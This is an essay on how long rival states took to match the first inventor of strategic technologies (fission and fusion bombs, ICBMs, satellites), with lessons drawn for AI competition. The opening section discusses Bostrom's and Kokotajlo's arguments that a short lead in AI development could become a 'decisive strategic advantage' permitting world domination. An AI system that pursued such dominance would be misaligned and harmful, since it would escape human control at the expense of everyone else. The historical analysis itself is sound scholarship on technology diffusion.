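# How long rivals took to match the first inventor of strategic technologies, and what this implies for AI

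## What a replication lag is and how to date one

A replication lag is the time between when a leader first achieves a defined capability and when a rival achieves the same one. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, so the lag for the fission bomb was 49 months. The lag matters because a state that alone holds a weapon can threaten with it or plan around it, and it loses much of that freedom once a rival has the weapon too.

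Governments also pay for leads in advance. In *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, Brow (2017) asked how long a state can expect a military advantage to last. At the time, estimates put the cost of the Pentagon's next set of advantages at $18 billion or more over five years.

AI has made the question more important. OpenAI has suggested that the first years of the Cold War may be the closest historical analogue for AI's effect on international security. RAND has modelled when an early lead in artificial general intelligence becomes lasting dominance and when it stays temporary. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme outcome a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to permit complete world domination.

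Bostrom's example shows how a short lead could get that far. Suppose an AI project needs twelve months to go from human-level to far superhuman ability, with nine months of slower progress and then three of very fast progress. A rival follows six months behind. The leader finishes in month 12, and the rival does not reach the fast stretch until month 15.

How much a six-month lead matters depends on how much happens in those six months. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could probably have conquered the world. If progress ran 10 to 100 times faster, the argument goes, a lead of roughly four months to three years would be enough. Kokotajlo later withdrew the part of the argument about how easily a leader would keep such a lead, but not this estimate of how large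 a lead is needed. The premise is hard to check, since no state ever got thirty years ahead of all the others.

### How a follower catches up

A channel is a route by which a follower gains what it needs. The main ones are:

- espionage;
- publication, including the leader's own scientific papers;
- hardware that the follower captures or buys;
- people whom the follower hires or seizes;
- licensing, where the leader sells the right to make the thing;
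- independent work.

Most followers use several methods at once. Bostrom retells a story in which a Japanese expedition around AD 300 captured silkworm eggs and four Chinese girls, and forced the girls to explain how to make silk. He warns that the story may be too good to be true. Still, a raider would have reason to take both, because the eggs are of little use to someone who has never raised silkworms.

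The girls in the story had what scholars of technology call tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, following Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, defines explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy in documents. Tacit knowledge has not been formulated this way, and perhaps cannot be. A spy can photograph a blueprint, but a follower without experienced people has to relearn the tacit knowledge by trial and error. A follower with the complete design may also lack a bottleneck input, meaning a scarce material, machine or plant without which the design is useless. For the atomic bomb, this was plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

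Once a country has used a technology, Brow points out, others know at least that it is feasible, and they have to decide how to respond. The demonstration effect is the help a follower gets from merely knowing that the thing can be done, and a leader can hardly withhold it. This knowledge rules out the possibility that the whole effort is a waste, which makes heavy spending easier to justify.

But imitation does not always get easier as the gap widens. Bostrom compares the follower to a racing cyclist, who gets shelter from the riders just ahead but loses it by falling too far behind. A follower several generations behind may be unable to use what it learns about the newest generation.

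### Six races and their lags

Bostrom collected dates for six technologies that the Cold War superpowers regarded as strategically important, for military or symbolic reasons. The lags are approximate.

| Technology | Leader | Nearest follower | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
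| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human launch | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Multiple independently targetable warheads on one missile | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically significant projects. That range is fair, but the six cases fall into two groups. Three lags are four months or less, and three are three years or more, so the median of 20 months is not close to any of them. The six cases are also not independent. The three short lags come largely from one contest in rocketry, because the R-7, the Soviet ICBM, was also the basis of the rockets that launched the first satellite and the first human into space.

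Bostrom acknowledges in a note that the figures also depend on judgements about what counts as the same capability. The table gives a lag of 36 months for the fusion bomb, which fits only the Soviet test of 1955. But it lists the year as 1953, when the Soviets tested an earlier bomb that got less of its energy from fusion. Bostrom left radar out because at least two countries used it within a couple of years of its introduction and exact figures in months are hard to find.

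### The ICBM race by different clocks

The missile race is a good place to see what such judgements do, because here they change the winner.

The Soviet R-7 made its first full-range flight in August 1957. Its American counterpart, Atlas, first flew the full 5,500 nautical miles of its test range on 28 November 1958, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 5*. By this measure, the Soviet Union led by about 15 months. Bostrom, however, counts deployed systems with a range above 5,000 kilometres. The United States declared the Atlas D operational on 9 September 1959, according to Spaceline's *Atlas D Fact Sheet*, and the R-7 officially entered Soviet service on 20 January 1960, according to RussianSpaceWeb. By Bostrom's measure, the United States led by about four months.

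A third pair of dates begins on 31 October 1959, when three Atlas missiles with nuclear warheads went on full combat alert in California, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas* (2009). The first R-7 launch complex at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, became operational on 15 December that year, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *History of the R-7 launch facilies in Plesetsk*.

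| Event | Soviet Union | United States | Who led |
|---|---|---|---|
| First full-range flight | August 1957 | 28 November 1958 | Soviet Union, by 15 months |
| Official entry into service | 20 January 1960 | 9 September 1959 | United States, by 4 months |
| First missiles or launch complex ready for combat | 15 December 1959 | 31 October 1959 | United States, by 6 weeks |

Even the 15-month figure is open to argument, because the R-7 did not make a fully successful flight with a prototype of its standard warhead until 29 March 1958. If we count from that flight and accept the Atlas flight of November 1958 as its equal, the Soviet lead was eight months.

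Reference works also give different deployment dates. A historical note from EUCOM, the US military's European Command, gives 9 February 1959 as the date the R-7 became operational at Plesetsk, which would put the Soviet Union first by seven months. Military Periscope, a defence reference service, gives 1961, which would put the Soviet Union second by more than a year, yet it calls the R-7 the first operational ICBM. Those two claims are hard to reconcile, since an Atlas was on alert in 1959. The National Park Service's *Atlas ICBM* calls the Atlas D the first ICBM ever deployed. The R-7 dates of December 1959 and January 1960 look the most trustworthy because each is tied to a specific act, the first to the start of combat duty at a launch station and the second to a numbered government resolution. The February 1959 date may come from the Soviet military's renaming of the Plesetsk site that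 month.

A missile can also enter service before it is usable in numbers. The Soviet Union built only four launch sites for the improved R-7A, and the missiles took hours to prepare for launch, according to NTI's *Plesetsk Cosmodrome*. The United States fielded 30 Atlas Ds, each able to launch in about fifteen minutes. If deployment means having a force that commanders could rely on, the R-7 arguably never met that standard, and the Soviet date should be that of the first later missile that did.

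### What a measurement has to fix

The choice of event should depend on the purpose. First demonstration, meaning the first successful test or flight, is better for studying how quickly knowledge and skill spread. Operational deployment, when a technology is in service and usable in numbers, is better for studying power. The leader's and follower's dates should come from the same kind of event. Comparing the first successful R-7 flight with the first Atlas on alert would give the Soviet Union a lead of 26 months, but that figure measures neither the lag in demonstration nor the lag in deployment.

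Dating a lag also requires specifying the rival. Brow notes that an edge over a terrorist group or a poor state is easier to get, and lasts longer, than an edge over a near-equal. In Bostrom's table, the Soviet Union had the fission bomb 4 years after the United States, China 19 years after and North Korea 61 years after. All three are correct lags for the same invention. Bostrom uses the nearest follower, which shows when the leader stopped being alone but is of little use to a country that wants to know how long it will stay ahead of one particular enemy.

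The number of rivals affects the lag even when they are equally good. Bostrom sketches a model in which projects' finishing times follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is two years, two projects will finish about 27 months apart on average. With ten projects, the expected gap between the first two falls only to about 13 months. Strategic technologies rarely have more than a handful of serious contenders, so a gap of a year or two may need no special explanation.

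Dating a lag also requires choosing when to start the clock. Starting at the leader's success makes sense if the follower was reacting to it, but in the missile race neither side was. Siddiqi's NASA history *Challenge to Apollo* dates the Soviet decree ordering the R-7 to 20 May 1954, more than three years before any ICBM flew. Fabrication of Atlas began in early 1955. The four months between the two deployments therefore measure how close together two parallel projects finished, not how long it takes to copy a missile.

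The Soviet project took 39 months from the decree to the flight of August 1957, and 68 months from the decree to official service. Counting from the decision to try measures the effort better, but governments seldom decide on a single day. In Siddiqi's account, the main participants agreed on the missile's revised design in February 1954. The decree followed in May, an order in July raised the project to a matter of "state importance", and the Council of Ministers approved the draft plan only on 20 November. The starting date can move by up to nine months depending on which of these counts as the decision.

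Dating a lag also requires deciding whether a copy or a purchase counts the same as an independent design. Bostrom credits Britain with an ICBM in 1968 because it bought Polaris missiles from the United States. This seems right for judging whether Britain could deter an enemy, since the missiles work whoever made them, but it is misleading about what British industry could do in 1968. A follower that copies a design is an intermediate case, because it has learned to make the technology but may not have learned enough to make the next one.

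All of this assumes that the capability is a fixed threshold, such as a first nuclear test, which a country has either conducted or not. In many technologies, the leader keeps improving while the follower catches up, so there are two gaps to measure. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability.

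If both sides improve steadily, the relation between them is simple. Let *D* be the distance between them on some scale of capability, *a* the leader's speed and *b* the follower's. Then:

- backward-looking gap = *D* / *a*
- forward-looking gap = *D* / *b*

If a leader is 10 points ahead and gains 20 points a year while the follower gains 10, the backward-looking gap is six months, because the leader was at the follower's current level six months ago. The forward-looking gap is a year, because the follower needs that long to reach the leader's current level. The two gaps are equal only when both sides move at the same speed. The backward-looking gap can in principle be measured, but the forward-looking gap has to be forecast because it depends on the follower's future progress.

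In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated both gaps for Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model released in July 2026, and got about five months backward and nearly nine forward. The forward estimate starts from the April release of the American model used as the target, and counting from July instead reduces it to a little over five months. A forward-looking gap therefore needs a stated starting date as much as a historical lag does. AI developers also release models at intervals, so a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. An analyst can measure the gap from the older model, the newer one, or a curve fitted through all of the leader's models. scaling01 prefers the curve but acknowledges that it can hide a sudden change in the trend.

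### Cases that drop out of the count

A table of completed lags is biased even if every date is correct, because it leaves out attempts that were never completed. South Africa tested a satellite launcher in 1989 and cancelled the project in 1994. In Bostrom's table it has a dash, as do countries that never attempted a launch. Statisticians call an unfinished case like this censored, meaning that only the minimum length of the lag is known.

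Leaving out rivals that have not succeeded makes followers look faster than they are. Suppose nine rivals try to match an invention. Four succeed, after two, three, four and five years, and five are still trying after ten. The average lag among the successes is three and a half years, but the median rival has taken more than ten. Counting countries that never tried as failures would make followers look too slow. An accurate estimate would require a list of every serious attempt, including those that governments abandoned or kept secret, but no such list exists for most technologies.

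The other problem is how cases are chosen. People remember a contest as a race when two sides were close, which favours short lags. Other leads are famous because they lasted so long. Bostrom mentions China's monopoly on silk, which lasted more than two thousand years, and Brow chose stealth aircraft primarily because that advantage had lasted so long. Cases picked for their long or short lags can't show what lag is normal. Researchers can still compare them to look for what the slow cases had in common, provided that nobody reads the average as a forecast.

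### What a channel contributed

Brow and Kokotajlo use the atomic bomb's 49-month lag to support opposite arguments. Brow calls the American advantage relatively short, considering how quickly the Soviet Union reduced it. Kokotajlo cites the same interval as evidence that leads can survive leaks, because the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, and still needed four more years.

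The lag alone doesn't show how much espionage contributed. That depends on the difference between how long the follower took and how long it would have taken without spies, and only the first is on record. The Soviet Union took four years. If it would have needed five without spies, they saved it one year, and if it would have needed ten, they saved it six. Any claim that espionage or another channel was decisive relies on an estimate of this kind, even if it is unstated.

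It is hard to estimate how much time each channel of information saved a follower, because work on a large project runs in parallel. Suppose a follower needs four years to produce its plutonium and three to design the bomb. A stolen design that saves two years of design work doesn't bring the first test forward, because the plutonium still takes four years. Channels can also overlap. If a spy and a published paper supply the same fact, losing one of them wouldn't delay the follower, but losing both might delay it by a year. The time saved by each channel therefore need not add up to the total time saved.

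One of the few direct tests is the Nth Country Experiment, which the Livermore laboratory in California ran in the 1960s and which Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes. The laboratory asked three young physicists with no background in nuclear weapons to produce a credible bomb design from unclassified sources. This ruled out espionage, leaving publication and independent work. However, the experiment covered only the design, not making plutonium or building a factory. The physicists also knew from the start that atomic bombs work, so the demonstration effect remained.

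Public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, is closer to a case of purely independent replication. Cryptographers at the British government's communications security group worked out two of its central ideas in the early 1970s and kept them secret. Academic researchers discovered the same ideas in 1976 and 1978, without stolen papers, defectors, or knowledge that anyone had done it before. The lag was a few years, on a problem that required no scarce materials or industrial plant.

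## The atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949

Building an atomic bomb required hundreds of tons of uranium and a new industry to process it, whereas cryptographers could invent public-key encryption with pencil and paper. When the United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, the Soviet Union had neither the uranium nor the industry. Soviet spies inside the American project had given Moscow a detailed description of the bomb by October 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test its own until 29 August 1949.

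An atomic bomb can use either highly enriched uranium, which takes enormous plants to make, or plutonium, which a nuclear reactor makes from ordinary uranium. The Manhattan Project pursued both. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022), the sites that produced the two materials, Oak Ridge and Hanford, took 80 percent of the project's spending. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons and where the most famous spies worked, took 4 percent.

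### From a small laboratory to a crash programme

In the autumn of 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD Report, in which a British committee concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible. The Soviet government had it about as early as American scientists did, but did not act on it. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, says this was because the German army was driving towards Moscow and because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the material was disinformation (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018).

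According to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics, concluded without help from spies that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942. Stalin ordered a research project that September, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of it early in 1943. It had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff that year, by Ord's count. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked for another 400 people, and Holloway estimates that the whole project then employed at most about 1,000.

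On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the state's first priority. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people, including miners and builders, worked on the Soviet project in some way. The Manhattan Project had employed about 125,000 at its peak.

Soviet leaders had good evidence that a bomb was feasible before Hiroshima, so their response to the bombing was not purely a demonstration effect. Their agents had even reported that the Americans would test a bomb in July 1945. But according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's book, neither Stalin nor Beria had understood how much the weapon would matter in international politics. Hiroshima removed Beria's doubts about the intelligence and showed Stalin the bomb's political importance.

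The Soviet test came four years and nine days after the decree. A single crash programme, which began when the American success became public, therefore took up nearly all of the 49-month lag.

### Uranium sets the pace

In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get its uranium. Before the war the metal had few uses beyond making a yellow pigment, so hardly anyone had looked for it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, set out to buy up the rest of the world's supply. According to Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the United States controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, while Ord says the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of high-grade ore. The Soviet Union had only a couple of tonnes in 1943. It openly asked the United States, then its ally, for a kilogram of purified uranium, and the Americans deliberately sent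 an impure sample.

Defeated Germany supplied uranium that the Soviet programme lacked. In 1945 a Soviet team that included Yulii Khariton, later the head of the Soviet weapons laboratory, found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. American troops had already removed about 1,000 tons from an area due to pass to Soviet control. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found very large deposits in the Erzgebirge, the mountains along the Czech border in the Soviet zone of Germany. Most of the early programme's uranium came from Eastern Europe, where some 200,000 people were mining it by 1951. Groves's monopoly held for the first year or so, when the Soviet programme most needed ore, but eventually failed because uranium turned out to be fairly common.

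Kurchatov's experimental reactor started up in December 1946, and the first production reactor, which made plutonium for the bomb, followed in June 1948. Holloway says that technical problems then closed this reactor for a year, but the stoppage was probably shorter, because the bomb was tested in August 1949. The enrichment plants had longer delays and delivered no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Kurchatov had first promised bombs in 1947. Beria had to tell Stalin that the programme would miss that date, and the date later slipped again. The 1949 test shocked Washington, but it came two years later than Kurchatov had first promised.

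Comparing the two programmes shows where the Soviet Union lost time. The American dates for the crash programme and the first reactor come from Ord and Gordin.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme begins | September 1942 | August 1945 | 35 |
| First reactor runs | December 1942 | December 1946 | 48 |
| First bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 49 |

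The Soviet lag grew by 13 months between the start of the crash programme and the first reactor. Some of that reflects American reactor research done before September 1942, but the Soviet search for uranium also took place in this period. The lag hardly changed after that, since going from a working reactor to a bomb took the Americans about 31 months and the Soviet Union about 32. The Americans had to invent their bomb, while the Soviet designers had a description of it, so the Soviet Union should have completed this step much faster if design had been the slow part. The Soviet Union was also poorer and was building plutonium plants after a ruinous war, which could easily have used up whatever time the description saved.

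### What each channel supplied

Scientists had published the basic physics before anyone could stop them. A German chemist announced the discovery of fission around the start of 1939, and that April a French team showed in *Nature* that a chain reaction was possible. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, then worked out the conditions for an explosive reaction, using a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in England. Peierls and Otto Frisch based their secret memorandum, which led to the British programme, on the same paper. Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish the paper.

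Published research helped rivals only if the right people read it. In 1940 an American group published its discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. Soviet physicists overlooked the article until 1943, when they learned from spies' reports why plutonium mattered.

The Soviet physicists could use such leads because they were already skilled. A nuclear physics department opened in Leningrad in 1932, and a Leningrad institute built Europe's first cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator (Shamberg, *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, 2001). Khariton had spent two years in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge. Holloway thinks the Soviet physicists could have gone ahead without intelligence, though more slowly.

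The spies supplied a great deal. In 1944 Kurchatov noted that his latest batch of documents ran to about 3,000 pages. The most important material reached Moscow in two waves:

- In March 1943 it learned that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium, and that such a reactor would make plutonium suitable for a bomb. Soviet physicists had believed that a reactor needed enriched uranium, which put one out of reach.
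- Between late 1944 and October 1945 it received descriptions of the plutonium bomb from several people at Los Alamos. The fullest came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born communist who had joined the British programme in 1941. (Fuchs also passed on early American ideas for a fusion weapon.)

Kurchatov wrote that espionage had let his project "bypass many very labor-intensive phases". Secrecy limited how far the information spread. He could not tell most of his colleagues where it came from, so he suggested promising lines of research at seminars and let them redo the work. Many of them believed another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for brilliant intuition.

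Fuchs also made the American monopoly less useful while it lasted. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Moscow knew from his reports that the United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947. Stalin could take a hard line over Europe, knowing that so few weapons could not defeat him.

The US government published the Smyth Report, its official history of the project, on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves wanted a clear line between what scientists could and could not discuss. The report explained in general terms how the Americans had produced plutonium and enriched uranium, but by Ord's account it mostly confirmed what Soviet spies had already reported. One exception was a problem in the production reactors. The second edition dropped a sentence about it in an attempt to restore secrecy, and Soviet readers who compared the two editions noticed the omission.

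The Soviet Union also took people from Germany, and about 200 of them worked on enrichment and other parts of the project. The most valuable was Nikolaus Riehl, who helped set up the plant that made uranium metal for the reactors. After the 1949 test he became the only German to receive the title Hero of Socialist Labour. The German bomb project had never come close to a weapon, so its veterans had no working design to pass on. But Riehl knew how to process uranium on an industrial scale, the kind of skill the Soviet programme lacked.

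### A copy first, then a better bomb

The first Soviet device copied the American plutonium design. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose this design because they were under pressure to produce a bomb quickly. Using a design that had already worked was also safer for the people involved. The scientists had a story that Beria had listed who would be shot and who imprisoned if the test failed. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but thinks the story reflects how they saw their position.

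By Khariton's account, Soviet designers also had a better bomb of their own, which they tested in 1951. Gordin's article dates the second Soviet test to 24 September 1951 and gives its yield as 38 kilotons, compared with about 21 for the Nagasaki bomb that the first device had copied. Soviet physicists were therefore probably capable of more by 1949 than the copy suggests. But the two-year gap between tests suggests that the Soviet Union did not yet have a usable nuclear force in 1949. In 1954, its stockpile was still only about a tenth the size of the American one.

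### How much time did the spies save?

Ord reports that historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The two-year figure comes from the historian Richard Rhodes, who based it mainly on plutonium, which the Soviet Union learned about from spies in March 1943 and would otherwise not have learned about until August 1945. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Soviet scientists could have had a bomb ready in 1951 or 1952 without stolen information, which implies a saving of 16 to 40 months. A writer in The New York Review of Books claims more narrowly that reports on how to work plutonium metal must have saved months of trial and error.

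In the early 1990s, some veterans of Soviet intelligence claimed that they, not the scientists, had produced the bomb. Khariton and Smirnov rejected this in *The Khariton version* (1993). A companion article, *Soviet scientists speak out*, points to the nuclear research that Soviet physicists had done before 1941. Everyone in the dispute had a reputation at stake, so their testimony settles little. The argument from industry is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on who deserves the credit.

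Gordin argues that the uranium shortage, run-down heavy industry and the needs of the civilian economy slowed the Soviet programme most. Stolen documents could do little about any of these. In a reply to a reader of his post *Why spy?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) says that it is hard to quantify how much time spying saved, because Soviet scientists redid all of the work themselves. He also notes that most of the work of making a bomb is producing the fissile material. Soviet spies learned something about those processes, but Soviet engineers had to figure out most of it for themselves.

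If plutonium production set the date, Fuchs's description of the bomb may have saved little time. The reports of March 1943 probably mattered more, because they pointed the project towards a reactor it could actually build, which was the first step in producing plutonium. Rhodes's argument rests on these reports, so the objection that industry set the pace weakens it less than it would weaken an argument based on intelligence from Los Alamos. But the 29 months of early warning did not shorten the programme by 29 months, because for most of that time Kurchatov had a small laboratory and almost no uranium.

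Spying seems to have saved the Soviet Union one to two years. A saving of much more than two years looks unlikely, because the country had another route to a bomb through highly enriched uranium. Holloway says the first Soviet bomb would have used this material if it had been available sooner, in a simpler type of weapon that needed much less design work. It became available in 1951, so even if the plutonium bomb had run into serious trouble without the spies, the Soviet Union could have had a bomb only about two years later than it did. The two-year limit is rough, because spies helped with enrichment too, and because a country without a plutonium route would have put more effort into enrichment.

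One find in Germany may have saved nearly as much time. According to Khariton, Kurchatov thought the 100 tons of uranium oxide from Neustadt had saved a year in building the first reactor. Holloway takes this to mean the experimental reactor of 1946, while Ord applies it to the first plutonium reactor. In either case, the oxide relieved the uranium shortage that was delaying everything else, which much of the intelligence from Los Alamos could not do.

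### What the Americans expected

American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb were nearly all too late. Most of the figures below come from Gordin.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | about 1951 |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | about 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 |
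| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

People with more secret information tended to predict a later date for the Soviet bomb. Groves knew how hard the industrial work had been and how little uranium he had left for anyone else. He was right about these obstacles, but he wrongly judged the Soviet economy by what it could do in normal circumstances. Stalin could strip factories from occupied countries and make prisoners do the manual labour. Groves also knew more than anyone about Soviet spying but, as far as Gordin can tell, left it out of his estimates.

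Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) says that only the Air Force correctly predicted the date of the first Soviet bomb, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected it in the mid- to late 1950s. But the Air Force would deliver American bombs in any nuclear war, which gave it a reason to prefer an early date. Gordin says the Navy leaned towards a late date for the opposite reason. The Air Force's success is therefore weak evidence that it had a better method. The post also says that forecasters overlooked the 40 percent of the world's known uranium reserves that lay inside the Soviet Union. However, Soviet officials did not know where to find uranium in 1945, so the figure probably reflects later discoveries.

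The most common forecast was that the Soviet Union would catch up in five years, and people who said this in 1945 were still saying it in 1947. Few forecasters specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile, so they could agree on a number while predicting different events. Kurchatov knew the Soviet programme better than any American, but his forecast was too early rather than too late, as he promised a bomb in 1947.

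### Britain, France and China

The next three countries to build a bomb had very different kinds of help. Their programmes are easier to compare when the time is counted from each country's decision to build as well as from the American test. The date of the French decision is the least certain, because French governments moved towards a bomb gradually over several years.

| Country | Decision | First test | Years from decision | Years after first US test |
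|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | September 1942 | July 1945 | 2.8 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5.1 | 14.6 |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9.8 | 19.3 |

Britain had the best help of any rival at first. British scientists worked at Los Alamos throughout the last year of the war, and some of them contributed to the bomb's design. In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which ended the sharing of nuclear secrets even with allies. British scientists still had what they had learned, but they lost access to American plants, data and material. Britain had to build its own reactors and plutonium works, with far less urgency and fewer people than the Soviet Union. Fuchs helped both the British and Soviet programmes. After the war he worked at Harwell,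 which The Spectator Australia calls the centre of Britain's atomic weapons programme.

France had no comparable help with weapons, although several French scientists had worked on reactors in wartime Canada. It took so long mainly because it did not decide to build a bomb until December 1954, more than nine years after the American test. The work after that decision took less time than Britain's.

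China is the clearest example of a patron withdrawing its help. In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb and its technical data. It went back on the promise in June 1959 and recalled its specialists in the summer of 1960. By then it had helped to train Chinese scientists and had supplied equipment for an enrichment plant. China finished the plant, designed the bomb itself and tested it a little over four years after the specialists left. Nobody can say how much sooner China would have tested a bomb if they had stayed. But the Soviet Union had already given much of the help that was hardest to replace, and it mainly held back the design. The McMahon Act left Britain in nearly the reverse position, with the design knowledge but without the plants.

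### Is the design the hard part?

In the Nth Country Experiment, Livermore asked young physicists to design a bomb from public sources, to test how much keeping the design secret could achieve. The "Nth country" was whichever country might get the bomb next. The laboratory expected the project to take a year, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) dates it from May 1964 to April 1967. Two physicists with new doctorates began the work, a third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left in 1966. The laboratory judged their final design credible, according to the National Security Archive (2025), and a veteran designer told them it would have worked.

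That result seems to count against Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who argued in 1995 that bomb-making depends on tacit knowledge. In their view, designers learn judgement from senior colleagues, and engineers learn their skills by practice. They concluded that if everyone with these skills retired without passing them on, the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

The experiment is weaker evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi than it looks. The physicists were unusually able, and the editor of the project's report suggested that not just any three could have done it. They also never had to build anything, so the experiment did not test the practical skills that the pair emphasised. To prevent tacit communication, the laboratory made the physicists communicate with their supervisors only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have told them that they were on the right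 track.

The national programmes partly fit the tacit-knowledge argument. Gordin notes that no country has built its first bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did, although every later country knew that it could be done and some had detailed designs. But a shortage of plutonium or enriched uranium would produce the same pattern. Britain is the best case for separating the two explanations, because its scientists had the hands-on experience that Soviet designers lacked. If that experience had been the main bottleneck, Britain should have gone from decision to bomb faster than the Soviet Union. It took nearly two years longer, which suggests that priority and industrial effort mattered more.

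## The hydrogen bomb, 1952 to 1955

A hydrogen bomb gets part of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, and needs an atomic bomb to start the fusion. A country that sets out to build one therefore usually has the uranium, plants and experienced designers that the Soviet Union lacked in 1945. The two superpowers also started at almost the same time, whereas their crash programmes for the atomic bomb had begun 35 months apart. President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that American work would continue, and the Soviet government ordered its own on 26 February, according to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*. Even so, the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb of the modern type three years after the United States did.

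### From Mike to the Soviet two-stage bomb

The United States exploded its first hydrogen device, called Mike, on a Pacific atoll on 1 November 1952. The explosion had the force of about 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons), nearly 500 times that of the Nagasaki bomb. But Mike was not a usable weapon, because its liquid fuel had to be kept extremely cold and the device weighed about 80 tons with its refrigeration equipment.

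The Soviet test of 12 August 1953 was much smaller, at 400 kilotons, but the device weighed about 4.5 tons and an aircraft could have carried it. In the spring of 1954 the United States tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry, starting on 1 March with Bravo, the largest US nuclear explosion.

On 22 November 1955 a Soviet aircraft dropped a bomb that worked on the same general principle as Mike. It yielded 1.6 megatons because its designers had halved its power for safety. Zhang (2026) dates the test to 20 November, but the 22nd is more likely because German Goncharov, who helped develop and test the bomb, gives that date in *Thermonuclear Milestones*.

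### Was the 1953 device a hydrogen bomb?

The physicist Andrei Sakharov conceived the 1953 device, known in English as the Layer Cake, in which conventional explosives squeezed alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) explains that conventional explosives are too weak to compress the fuel enough for much fusion. A more powerful Layer Cake would soon have become too large for an aircraft or used too much scarce material. In a two-stage bomb such as Mike, an atomic bomb compresses a separate body of fusion fuel far more strongly, and designers can make the explosion almost as large as they like.

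In September 1953 an American panel that included the physicist Hans Bethe studied fallout from the Soviet test and concluded that the device did not have two stages. Bethe later called it "a glorified booster", meaning an atomic bomb with some fusion added, but J. Carson Mark, an American weapons designer, saw no reason not to call it a hydrogen bomb. Fusion supplied about 20 percent of the energy in both the Layer Cake and Mike, so that share does not settle whether the Layer Cake was a hydrogen bomb. The label also mattered in American politics, because a Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1953 would have supported people such as the physicist Edward Teller, who complained that opponents had held up the American programme.

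*The Soviet Response*, a short general history, puts the 1953 Soviet test nine months after Mike. Bostrom counts 36 months, to November 1955. Other definitions give different gaps, shown here in whole months. The American dates come from Goncharov's *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* (1997).

| Event | United States | Soviet Union | Who led |
|---|---|---|---|
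| First test to produce fusion | May 1951 | August 1953 | United States, by 27 months |
| First test often called a hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | August 1953 | United States, by 9 months |
| First two-stage test | November 1952 | November 1955 | United States, by 36 months |
| First two-stage bomb that aircraft could carry | March 1954 | November 1955 | United States, by 20 months |
| First fusion bomb of any type that aircraft could carry | March 1954 | August 1953 | Soviet Union, by 6 months |
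| First fusion bomb dropped from an aircraft | May 1956 | November 1955 | Soviet Union, by 6 months |

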